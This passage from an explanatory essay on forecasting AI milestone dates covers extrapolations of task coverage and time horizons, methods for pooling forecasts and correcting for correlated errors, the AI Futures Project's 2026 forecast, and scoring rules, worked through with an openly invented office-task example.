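| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) extrapolated all of Hanson's answers in this way and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The same method gave a median of 36 years for a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

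Experience seems to explain part of this tenfold gap. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers from people with less than ten years' experience implied 24 more years, answers from those with at least ten implied 86, and answers from the eight with at least 20 implied 142. A recent speedup in progress would produce this pattern, because newcomers would have seen only the fast years, while veterans would average them with the slow ones. Two-thirds of the respondents did say that progress in their field was accelerating. AI Impacts also allows that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

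The method gives later dates than asking experts for a date directly. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that experts expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, while specialists thought their fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance in the past 20, with little sign of acceleration. One of her explanations is that so few people had answered the question about distance that the sample may have been full of slow fields or hard-to-impress researchers. It is also unclear how to turn estimates for individual fields into a date for AI as a whole. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level, but a few fields could be enough, or an essential field might not exist yet.

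The forecasts for language now look much too late. Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in about 2093, but by March 2026 AI was matching or beating professionals in most GDPval comparisons, which largely involve written work. Mitchell's answer implied a date near 2400, but by the early 2020s language models could solve most of the letter-string puzzles she had used to study analogy. Progress in robotic grasping is harder to judge because there is no agreed measure of it.

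The specialists may have judged the past reasonably well. Most of the error came from extrapolating their estimates in a straight line. If a field has covered 10% of the distance and its total progress doubles every five years, it needs another 17 years, not the 180 that a straight line gives. Three of the specialists Hanson added in 2015 and 2016, in data analysis, language and robotics, had already reported acceleration in just the previous two to five years. A forecaster who extrapolated from those years alone would have got much earlier dates.

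Hanson hasn't changed his mind much. He told The Blaze that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150, because impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and people are bad at judging how much is left to do. That is a fair warning about enthusiasm, but it also applies to his own method, since a specialist can't say that a field has come 5% of the way without judging the whole distance. Coverage of a fixed task list is better in this respect because anyone can count the tasks, but forecasting a date from it still requires a curve for how coverage grows over time.

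### Why coverage may follow an S-curve

The tasks in a job differ in how capable an AI has to be to do them. If a few tasks are very easy, a few are very hard and most are somewhere in between, then coverage, the share of tasks AI can do, rises slowly at first as capability increases, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-curve.

The usual choice is the logistic curve, which is easiest to understand through odds, the share of tasks AI can do divided by the share it can't. Coverage of 50% means odds of 1, 80% means 4, 95% means 19 and 99% means 99. On a logistic curve, equal steps in capability multiply the odds by the same number. If capability rises steadily, the odds double at regular intervals, as a time horizon does. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by 5.2, so it takes as long as going from 50% to 84%.

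The uplift model turns out to make the same assumption. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup from automating a share *f* of the work when the automated part takes almost no time:

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Subtracting one from the uplift gives *f* / (1 − *f*), the odds corresponding to coverage *f*. Exponential growth in (uplift − 1) is therefore equivalent to logistic growth in coverage. An uplift of 2 means AI does half the coding work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. Kokotajlo's three numbers amount to a forecast that coverage of coding will go from 50% to 95% in 21 months.

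METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates coverage more explicitly. Thomas Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with 8 parameters where the original has 33. He left out the time horizon altogether, because he thinks the concept is too poorly defined to support the assumptions that the larger model rests on it. The share of AI research and development that AI can automate is

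*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

where *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of the software. Their product is effective compute, a measure of how capable the best AI is. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further progress turns into further automation. Software efficiency improves at the rate

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

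where *L* is the human workforce. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the share 1 − *f* that remains, and research speeds up. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and computing power, and *β* sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

A rough calculation with the middle of Kwa's ranges comes close to the model's result. He put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The middle, 37.5%, corresponds to odds of 0.6. For *f* to reach 99%, which is odds of 99, the odds have to grow 165-fold. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, from 2.6-fold growth in computing power multiplied by 5-fold growth from software. With *v* in the middle of its range, this multiplies the odds by about 2.5 a year, so 165-fold growth takes a little under six years, until late 2031. The model's median is 2032, which also takes into account slower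 growth in computing power from 2029 and faster research from automation.

Kwa's result is much later than Kokotajlo's May 2028, partly because the milestones differ. Kokotajlo's calculation stops at 95% of coding, and Kwa's at 99% of all AI research. Moving Kokotajlo's line from 95% to 99% adds only a year. The rest of the gap comes mostly from a difference in pace, since the odds double every five months in Kokotajlo's model and about every nine months in the middle of Kwa's ranges.

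Some of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In his model, automation never reaches 100%, and AI's strength at one task can't make up for its weakness at another. He found that the date depends mostly on *v* and *β*, and that 99% automation comes after 2036 only if both are unfavourable. He suspects that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That seems too confident for a model with inputs he calls educated guesses. He also couldn't backtest the model, because there was too little automation before 2025.

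An S-curve can give an earlier date than a straight line, as it does for Anthropic's automation levels. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's graph of the share of research work at each level, and got a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in late 2027. The share of work that Claude leads was about 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 95% around the end of 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points reaches it in March 2027. Growth on a logistic curve speeds up until coverage reaches 50% and then slows, so extrapolating from near the bottom gives an early date.

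We cannot tell from either line when SAR will arrive, because SAR must also work without human supervision, which is level five on the automation scale. Anthropic's figures for that level are all zero, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate.

### When the last tasks are the hardest

A logistic curve already slows down near the top, but the automation of real work could slow down more. The data come from tasks AI has already learned to do, so they contain little information about the ones it hasn't. There might be a long tail of tasks that need far more capability than the rest, or AI might master the last 20% almost at once. The AI Futures Project's full model has a parameter for this. It also lets the automation curve level off at 105% instead of 100%, so that AI masters every coding task at some finite level of capability. The 105% is somewhat arbitrary, as Kwa says, but a curve that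 never reaches 100% would mean that people are always better than AI at some important coding tasks.

A few essential tasks can matter more than a long tail of others. Suppose a milestone needs AI to do five essential tasks, and each has a 50% chance of being within its reach by 2030 (invented numbers). If the five are independent, the chance that AI can do all of them by then is only 3%. They are probably not independent, since the same advances help with all of them, but the milestone still can't be reached until AI can do the last one. For example, Brendan Halstead thinks, in the August update, that AC could be held up by "epistemics and alignment", meaning whether AI reasons soundly and does what its users want, even after its technical skill is good enough. The present uplift trend already includes some of this effect, but it would slow if these qualities improved more slowly than technical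 skill.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks something like this will happen in most jobs. In his view, once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI, but the work between the tasks remains essential and is hard to define. He therefore expects no sudden change even when AI can do 100% of the listed tasks. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October Ars Technica report on a study that fits this account. The study found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all of the code.

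The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's November assessment, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress there from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this well, since METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if the finding is right, it applies to a time when Claude led perhaps a quarter of the work, and Amdahl's law implies that bottlenecks become severe later. If AI does 50% of the work, the rest limits the speedup to 2 times, which is easy to miss while the actual speedup is lower. At 95%, the remaining 5% takes up nearly all the time.

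Narayanan's argument applies fully to AC and SAR, because both require AI to do everything essential. It applies much less to a milestone that counts tasks on a fixed list and tolerates some failures.

### Both routes in the worked example

The forecaster with the 500 office tasks first estimates the threshold. Her numbers are again invented. On her list, 95% of the tasks take an employee no more than 25 hours. The trend in time horizons comes from tidy software problems, while her tasks involve missing files and ambiguous instructions, so an 80% time horizon of 25 hours wouldn't be enough. She guesses that AI needs a horizon 40 times as long as the office work it can handle, which gives a threshold of 1,000 hours. The factor could be as low as 7 or as high as 240, so her 80% interval for the threshold is 170 to 6,000 hours.

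Today's horizon is 8 hours. Reaching 1,000 takes log₂(125), or 7 doublings, and at 5 months each that is 35 months.

To find the range, she first puts both uncertainties in the same form. Her threshold interval extends about 2.6 doublings to either side of 1,000 hours, and 2.6 is 37% of 7. The uncertainty in the doubling time is 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 35%. If the two errors are independent, the combined figure is

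√(0.37² + 0.35²) = 0.51.

This is the logarithm of 1.66, so the 80% interval runs from 21 months (35 divided by 1.66) to 58 months (35 multiplied by 1.66). She treats the arrival time as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a waiting time because it never goes below zero and has a longer tail on the late side. She ignores the error in today's 8 hours, since halving that figure would add only one doubling.

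For the coverage route, she has two corrected estimates, 25% at the end of 2025 and 40% now, and needs to project when coverage will reach 95%. If coverage keeps rising in a straight line at 15 points a year, the remaining 55 points will take 44 months. If it follows a logistic curve, the odds double every 12 months, as they did when they rose from 1/3 to 2/3. Coverage of 95% corresponds to odds of 19, which will take 4.8 more doublings, or 58 months. She prefers the logistic curve because she doubts that AI will master the hardest tasks on her list as quickly as the moderately difficult ones.

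She then checks how much the answer depends on her estimate of today's coverage, leaving last year's at 25%.

| Coverage today | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 months | 32 months |
| 40% | 44 months | 58 months |
| 30% | 156 months | 181 months |

Changing only one year's figure by ten points can move the logistic answer to under three years or over 15, depending on the direction, because it changes the apparent pace of progress. If she lowers both figures together, to 16% and 31%, the answer is 52 months, and if she raises both, to 34% and 49%, it is 57 months. So an overoptimistic panel hardly affects the answer, provided it was equally overoptimistic about last year. This is another reason to test both years' models on the same tasks.

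Those tests gave an 80% range of 8 to 22 points for the year's gain. Starting from today's 40%, coverage reaches the milestone in 36 months if the gain is 22 points and in 115 months if it is 8. Because the curve could also be wrong, she tries different ceilings on the share of tasks AI will ever be able to do.

| Ceiling | Time to 95% |
|---|---|
| 105% (AI eventually does every task) | 48 months |
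| 100% | 58 months |
| 97% | 72 months |
| 94% | Never |

All four curves pass through 25% and 40%, so she cannot use her measurements to choose between them. She adopts a lognormal distribution with a median of 58 months and an 80% interval of 28 to 120 months. She sets the early end well below 36 months because AI progress may speed up. The late end covers a slow pace or a ceiling of 97%, but she will have to allow separately for a ceiling below 95%.

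| Route | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 21 months (September 2028) | 35 months (November 2029) | 58 months (October 2031) |
| Coverage | 28 months (April 2029) | 58 months (October 2031) | 120 months (December 2036) |

The medians are almost two years apart, and she can express the disagreement in terms of coverage or horizon length. When the horizon reaches 1,000 hours, coverage on the logistic curve is only 83%. By the time coverage reaches 95%, a horizon that keeps doubling every five months would be about 25,000 hours, roughly four times the top of her range for the threshold. Either she has underestimated the horizon that office work requires, or coverage is about to grow faster than it did last year. She leaves both estimates as they are, because if she raised the threshold to 25,000 hours to make them agree, the threshold route would only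 repeat the result of the coverage route.

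## Combining the estimates into one forecast

The forecaster with the 500 office tasks has two forecasts of the same date. The threshold route gives a median of 35 months from the end of 2026, and the coverage route gives 58 months. Keeping only the one she trusts more would discard evidence, so she needs a rule for combining them. The usual rules give nearly the same median but very different widths, because they rest on different assumptions about how much information the second forecast adds to the first.

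### Three pooling rules

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) are the two forecasts' chances that the milestone arrives within *t* months, and *w* is the weight on the first, the pool is

*F*(*t*) = *w* × *F*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × *F*₂(*t*).

The threshold route gives a 79% chance by the end of 2030, 48 months away, and the coverage route gives 37%, so the pool with equal weights gives 58%. Pooling this way is exactly right if one method is sound, the other is worthless, and the first method's weight, *w*, is the chance that it is the sound one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces this pooling rule back to at least 1961. The pool's variance is the average variance of the forecasts plus a term for the distance between their centres, so the pool is wider when the forecasts disagree.

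The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average of densities, where a density *f*(*t*) is the probability per month around *t*:

*f*(*t*) = *f*₁(*t*)^*w* × *f*₂(*t*)^(1 − *w*) / *c*.

Dividing by *c* makes the probabilities sum to 100%. This rule favours dates that are plausible under both forecasts, and gives zero probability to any date that either forecast rules out. It assumes that the two sources together contain about as much evidence as one source. For example, combining two identical forecasts produces the same forecast.

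The third rule is Bayesian multiplication:

*f*(*t*) = *f*₁(*t*) × *f*₂(*t*) / (*f*₀(*t*) × *c*).

Here *f*₀ is the prior, which is what the forecaster would have believed without either source. Both forecasts include it, so she divides their product by it once to avoid counting it twice. The rule assumes that the two sources' errors are independent. Suppose an event has a 20% chance beforehand and each of two sources alone would raise that to 50%, which multiplies the odds by four. If the sources are independent, the odds go from 1/4 to 4, and the chance is 80%. Both pools would give 50%, which is the right answer if the two sources are based on the same chart.

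With her invented numbers and equal weights in the pools, the three rules give:

| Rule | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 43 months | 23 to 95 months |
| Logarithmic pool | 41 months | 23 to 75 months |
| Multiplication | 41 months | 27 to 63 months |

For multiplication, she uses a prior that is flat on a logarithmic time scale. The medians are within two months of each other, but the late ends of the intervals differ by up to 32 months.

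For lognormal forecasts like hers, the logarithmic pool's relative width depends only on the widths of the inputs, not on how far apart they are. This is a weakness, though it doesn't show in her example. If the coverage route had given 580 months instead of 58, with the same relative spread, the logarithmic pool would have a median of 88 months and an 80% interval of 49 to 159. That median is well past the threshold route's 90th percentile and far before the coverage route's 10th, so the pool would be centred on a date that is unlikely under both routes. Multiplying the forecasts has the same problem and would give an even narrower result. The linear pool would have two separate humps, which would describe that disagreement better.

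### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

If the individual forecasts are calibrated and differ from each other, their linear pool is underconfident, so its intervals contain the truth more often than their stated probability. Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool of two different calibrated density forecasts can't be calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting proved a similar result for yes-or-no events in 2010. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended this to any number of forecasts and showed that the pool is always too wide.

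If a forecast is calibrated, the probability it gave to the event happening by the actual date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the pool, this probability is the average of the individual forecasts' probabilities, so it is close to 0 or 1 only when most of them are close to the same extreme. The actual date therefore falls in the pool's tails too rarely.

The effect can be large. Suppose the arrival date is the sum of two unrelated quantities, and each of two forecasters knows one of them and is calibrated about the other. The 80% interval of their pooled forecast would then contain the truth 96% of the time. Someone who asked both forecasters what they knew, instead of averaging their forecasts, could add the two quantities and get the exact date.

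Although the linear pool's widening is a defect, it often helps in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that real forecasts are frequently too narrow, so widening them tends to improve their calibration. This probably applies to AI timelines, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the amount of widening depends on how much the forecasts disagree, which may have little to do with how overconfident they are. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that for realistic forecasts, the pool's underconfidence is proportional to the forecasts' expected disagreement. If two overconfident forecasts agree, pooling them would add almost no width, even though they should be widened as much as two equally overconfident forecasts that disagree.

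Statisticians have several ways to narrow the pool. One is to average the dates at each percentile instead of the probabilities at each date, which gives her about 25, 47 and 89 months for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. *A Kernel Score Perspective* finds that this is usually sharper than the linear pool, but still underconfident when the inputs are calibrated. Another is the beta-transformed pool, which *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies to forecasts of the time until a weather event. This method passes the linear pool's probabilities through a curve with two adjustable parameters. Setting both to 1 leaves the pool unchanged, while setting both to 2 turns roughly the 20th percentile into the 10th and shrinks her interval from 23–95 months to 28–72. Meteorologists estimate these parameters from past forecasts and outcomes, but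 a forecaster of AI milestones has no such data, so she would be choosing the width herself.

### Double counting

Multiplying the forecasts together gives the narrowest result, and it is the right rule when the sources are calibrated and independent. Estimates of AI progress are seldom independent, however. People who judge how much office work AI can do have usually seen METR's chart of time horizons, and some of what they report as experience of the work actually comes from the chart, so multiplying their forecast by one based on the trend line counts the same evidence twice.

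*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help* (2026) gives the general formula for the error of a weighted average. For two estimates with typical errors *a* and *b* and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the expected squared error is

*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρab*.

When the errors are independent, the last term vanishes and the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors. When they are correlated, the best weight on the first estimate is

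*w* = (*b*² − *ρab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*).

Her threshold route has a typical error of 0.40 in the logarithm of months, and her coverage route has one of 0.57. The best way to combine them depends on the correlation between their errors, as follows.

| Correlation | Weight on threshold route | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 41 months | 27 to 63 months |
| 0.3 | 74% | 40 months | 25 to 64 months |
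| 0.6 | 89% | 37 months | 22 to 61 months |
| 0.7 | 100% | 35 months | 21 to 58 months |

The first row is the result of multiplication. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval is hardly narrower in relative terms than the threshold route's own 21 to 58 months, so the work on coverage has added almost nothing to her precision. At 0.7 it adds nothing. Above that, the best weight on the coverage route becomes negative, so a later coverage date would make the combined forecast earlier. The arithmetic is correct, but few people would trust the result, and *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help* warns that negative weights can be unstable. It also stresses that correlations are hard to estimate from a limited number of past projects, and she guessed her 0.6 without data from any.

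Adding judges has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a panel of equally good experts whose errors have correlation *ρ* is equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent experts, however large the panel. If *ρ* is 0.6, the limit is 1.67 independent experts, and a panel of seven is equivalent to about 1.5.

Experts can also share information before they are surveyed. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models a network in which each expert sees some colleagues' forecasts and updates before reporting. Suppose three equally good experts start with independent estimates. Two of them see only the third's estimate, the third sees both of theirs, and each reports the average of their own estimate and those they have seen. The average of the three reports gives the third expert's original estimate a weight of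 44% and the others 28% each. In AI forecasting, a widely shared chart has a role somewhat like that of the third expert's estimate.

Averaging can underweight information that only one forecaster has. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) considers two experts who each have one private piece of information and share another. Averaging their forecasts gives the shared piece its full weight but halves the weight of each private piece. Multiplying adds up their evidence, so it gives the private pieces full weight but counts the shared piece twice. Ideally, each piece would count once, but that requires knowing what information each expert has.

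It is easier to find out whether trend charts influenced the judges' coverage estimates if the forecaster plans for this before collecting them. She can ask for the estimates before showing the judges any trend chart, and ask which results they already know. Better still, she can replace part of their opinion with tests, as the forecaster in the example did. The charts can have had little influence on whether an AI passed 50 attempts at an invoice. But both of her methods still extend the progress of the last two years, so if progress slows in 2028, both will give dates that are too early.

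### Choosing the weights

In many studies, a simple average of forecasts has done at least as well as an average with weights fitted to past errors. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Clemen had already asked in 1989 why the simple average was so robust.

One explanation for why equal weights often do as well as estimated ones, from Smith and Wallis, is that estimating weights adds error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises their argument that when the best weights are nearly equal, using equal weights loses little accuracy, whereas estimating the weights from limited data can lose more accuracy than it gains. Elliott calculated the largest possible gain from perfect weights and found that it was often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it. *Solving the Forecast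 Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same forecasts differ measurably in performance only if their weights are surprisingly far apart.

In this example, the choice of weights affects her forecast far less than her guess about the horizon that office work requires. If she put two-thirds of the weight in the linear pool on the threshold route, her median would move from 43 months to 40. With two-thirds on the coverage route, it would be 47.

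This research suggests that arguing over whether a source deserves a weight of 50% or 60% is a poor use of time, but it doesn't show that a forecaster should give equal weight to a careful test and a stranger's hunch. It mostly concerns weights estimated from past errors, and nobody has past errors for AGI.

### Mixing models with judgement

Research on company forecasts fairly strongly supports using both a model and a person. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared statistical models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did best. On average it raised *R*², the share of variation that the forecasts explained, by 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two inputs, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They checked these results on data they hadn't used for fitting, and assessed a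 simple rule of "50% model + 50% manager".

In most organisations, though, people adjust the model's forecast rather than average it with their own. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) examines this practice at makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products, which forecast monthly, and at a retailer that forecast weekly. Staff had adjusted 19% of the roughly 66,000 sales forecasts with recorded outcomes. The table gives the median percentage error of the adjusted forecasts, before and after the change.

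| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer | 21.2% → 43.2% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward changes to the forecasts improved accuracy at both the manufacturers and the retailer. Upward changes improved the typical forecast at the manufacturers, but the worst ones raised the average error from 29% to 40%. At the retailer, upward changes doubled the median error, and half were in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism, since staff planning a promotion tend to expect too much from it.

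Larger upward changes were also more reliable. At the manufacturers, 74% of them went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. People probably make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when the number merely looks wrong. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, reports that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies, but small ones often made forecasts worse.

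Economists' adjustments have a better record. The Boston Fed's *Man vs. Model* (1990) compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with three models run without adjustment. It also compared adjusted forecasts with unadjusted ones from the same models. Judgement usually improved accuracy, with some significant exceptions.

All these people forecast the same kinds of quantity repeatedly and soon learned how they had done. A sales planner who expects too much from a promotion finds out next month, but someone who moves an AGI forecast from 2030 to 2032 may wait years for a single result. Repetition also lets forecasters use past errors to correct new forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) finds that adding a fraction of the combined forecast's last error to the next one can improve accuracy by more than combining did. But the benefit largely disappears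 when forecasting four quarters ahead or using an older error, and AI timelines look much further ahead.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI forecasts is that a change works best when it has a specific reason that the model couldn't have included, such as a possible shortage of training data, rather than a feeling that the date is a bit early. The bias towards upward changes probably doesn't carry over in any simple way, because sales staff have a stake in high sales, and it isn't clear whether an AI forecaster's hopes or fears would make the date earlier or later.

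### The August 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project used both kinds of combination in its August 2026 forecast. It used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, then pooled the results. Each author could then adjust the pooled estimate.

The first method extrapolates coding uplift, and the second extrapolates the time horizon. The third uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AI Futures Project guesses how much a company would earn when it reached AC. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group expects growth to slow soon, so it uses a median of five to seven times a year. It acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers. Readers commenting on the forecast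 added that competition could hold revenue down even as capability rose, and that company pilots and vendor financing could raise revenue without any gain in capability.

Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined them in a weighted mixture, or linear pool. According to one reader who quoted the model's website, uplift made up 49.9% of Kokotajlo's mixture, with a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than the May 2028 date from his simple uplift calculation because the full model lets progress accelerate.

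The authors then made their adjustments. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier and made the forecast slightly more confident. Lifland made his later because of possible data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He allowed less for mistakes than he had with the group's older *AI 2027* model, because the new one was better tested. Halstead had reasons in both directions. Early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments in checkable tasks, which favoured an earlier date, but he also lowered the model's probabilities because he thought them overconfident. Lifland and colleagues give the adjusted forecasts:

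| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's one-month change is the kind that Fildes and colleagues found least useful, though it is too small to do much harm. His extra confidence matters more. The three methods had given basically the same date, and he took this as some reason to trust the result more. He argued that they had agreed "independently" because he had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what they implied.

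The argument assumes the methods are independent, but they share most of their parts because all three run inside the same model. The revenue and time-horizon methods estimate the capability level at which AC arrives, and the uplift method infers it from how fast uplift is growing. The rest of the model, including its assumptions about future computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research, then determines when AI reaches that level. The agreement is therefore much stronger evidence about the level AC requires than about how soon AI will reach it. Halstead mentions that nobody had updated the model's input series since December. If those series are too low, all three dates are too late. If shared parts account for half of each method's squared error, the correlation between the methods' errors is 0.5, and the three methods provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

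The methods also share an author. Kokotajlo chose the current uplift, the revenue at AC and the time horizon at AC, and his overall sense of how close AC is could easily have influenced all three, even if he didn't calculate the dates they implied. In April, one impressive model had led him to cut the time horizon he thought AC required to a third of its previous value. The time-horizon method is especially open to such influence because, as METR notes, changing a single parameter can move its date by about two decades.

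The AI Futures Project raises this possibility itself in a footnote to the forecast, saying that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose the parameters, though they tried not to look at the results. Lifland, however, did see the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters, as the footnote discloses. Trying not to look at the results protects only against deliberate tuning, and doesn't remove the influence of a belief they held before making any of the three guesses.

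Very close agreement between methods can be a sign that they share errors. Kokotajlo's uplift method alone had an 80% interval from about 3 to 57 months after the forecast, with a median of 14. If three methods had independent errors of that size, their medians would fall within 25% of each other only about 1% of the time. Agreement that close would suggest either that the methods are more accurate than their intervals imply, as Kokotajlo believes, or that their errors are shared. I think shared errors are more likely, because we know the methods have several parts in common, though both explanations could be partly true.

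Kokotajlo had a fourth source, a comparison of real progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed on quantitative measures, which the two later raised to about 75%. The scenario reached AC about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that speed, it would take 28 months, which gives mid-2027. This calculation is different from the others but not fully independent of them, because uplift is one of the measures in the comparison and the scenario's original date came from the same forecasting group.

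Agreement among forecasters who chose their inputs separately would be better evidence than agreement among one forecaster's own guesses. The three authors used the same model and the same three methods, and their medians are more than two years apart. Part of that gap comes from their adjustments, but it shows that people using the same methods can reach different dates.

Within three months, the model's estimate of the AI speedup, which all three methods shared, appeared to be too low. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive of the authors' model distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. METR's figures are uncertain, and a single unlikely outcome doesn't prove that the August forecast was overconfident.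 But agreement among the three methods could not have revealed an error in the speedup, whether too low or too high, because all three took it from the same model. After the surprise, the authors moved their dates earlier.

### The combined forecast in the worked example

The forecaster with the 500 office tasks rejects multiplying her two estimates because both rely on the same two years of progress. Weighting them for a correlation of 0.6 would allow for that overlap, but it would put 89% of the weight on the threshold route, which has the narrower interval. That interval is narrow only because she guessed that AI needs a horizon between 7 and 240 times as long as the office work it can handle. A wider guess would have reduced the weight, and it seems wrong to favour a route because she guessed a narrow range.

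She chooses the linear pool with equal weights. It may be too wide if both routes are calibrated, but she thinks they are more likely to be overconfident. It also keeps the coverage route's late dates, which the other rules cut back sharply. The invented results are:

| By the end of | Threshold route | Coverage route | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| 2030 | 79% | 37% | 58% |
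| 2032 | 97% | 65% | 81% |
| 2034 | 99% | 81% | 90% |

Her combined median is 43 months, or July 2030, and her 80% interval runs from November 2028 to November 2034. The combined 58% for 2030 doesn't show that arrival by then is likely under one route and unlikely under the other, so she keeps the separate columns beside the combined one.

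## What the record of past AI forecasts shows

Before relying on a combined date, a forecaster should check how similar forecasts have turned out. Since 2022, people have underestimated AI's progress on tests more often than they have overestimated it, and their forecasts of its effects on jobs and the economy have been more accurate. How much a forecaster should adjust for this depends on how many separate mistakes the record contains, and there are far fewer of these than there are forecasts.

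### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters averaged 0.096 and the general public about 0.121 on the questions in ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because everyone scores well on easy questions.

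Forecasters get the lowest (best) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

The logarithmic score has the same property but punishes confident mistakes much more. It is

−ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and giving 0% to something that then happens earns an infinitely bad score. If an event happens, forecasts of 2% and 8% have similar Brier scores, 0.96 and 0.85, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 2.5.

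For a date, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It compares the forecast's running total, *F*(*t*), with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 when the event happens, and adds up the squared gaps over time:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − step(*t*))² d*t*.

Suppose a forecast gives 25% to each year from 2028 to 2031 and the milestone arrives in 2029. The forecast's running totals are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the outcome's are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The squared gaps between them add up to a CRPS of 0.375 years. A forecaster who had named 2030 with certainty would score one year, because the CRPS of a single date is its distance from the true date. An AI timeline forecast with a 10% chance of "never" has an infinite CRPS if the milestone arrives, so the scorer has to stop counting at some year, such as 2100.

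The simplest way to check a set of forecasts is to count how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. If twenty 80% intervals are calibrated, 16 should contain the outcome on average. If the questions are also unrelated, the chance that 11 or fewer contain it is only about 1%.

But questions about AI are usually related. One better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and computer use within the same few months. If the twenty questions form four groups of five, and each group succeeds or fails together, there would be 11 or fewer hits 18% of the time. Nine misses may then count as only two or three independent ones.

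### Forecasts of what AI can do

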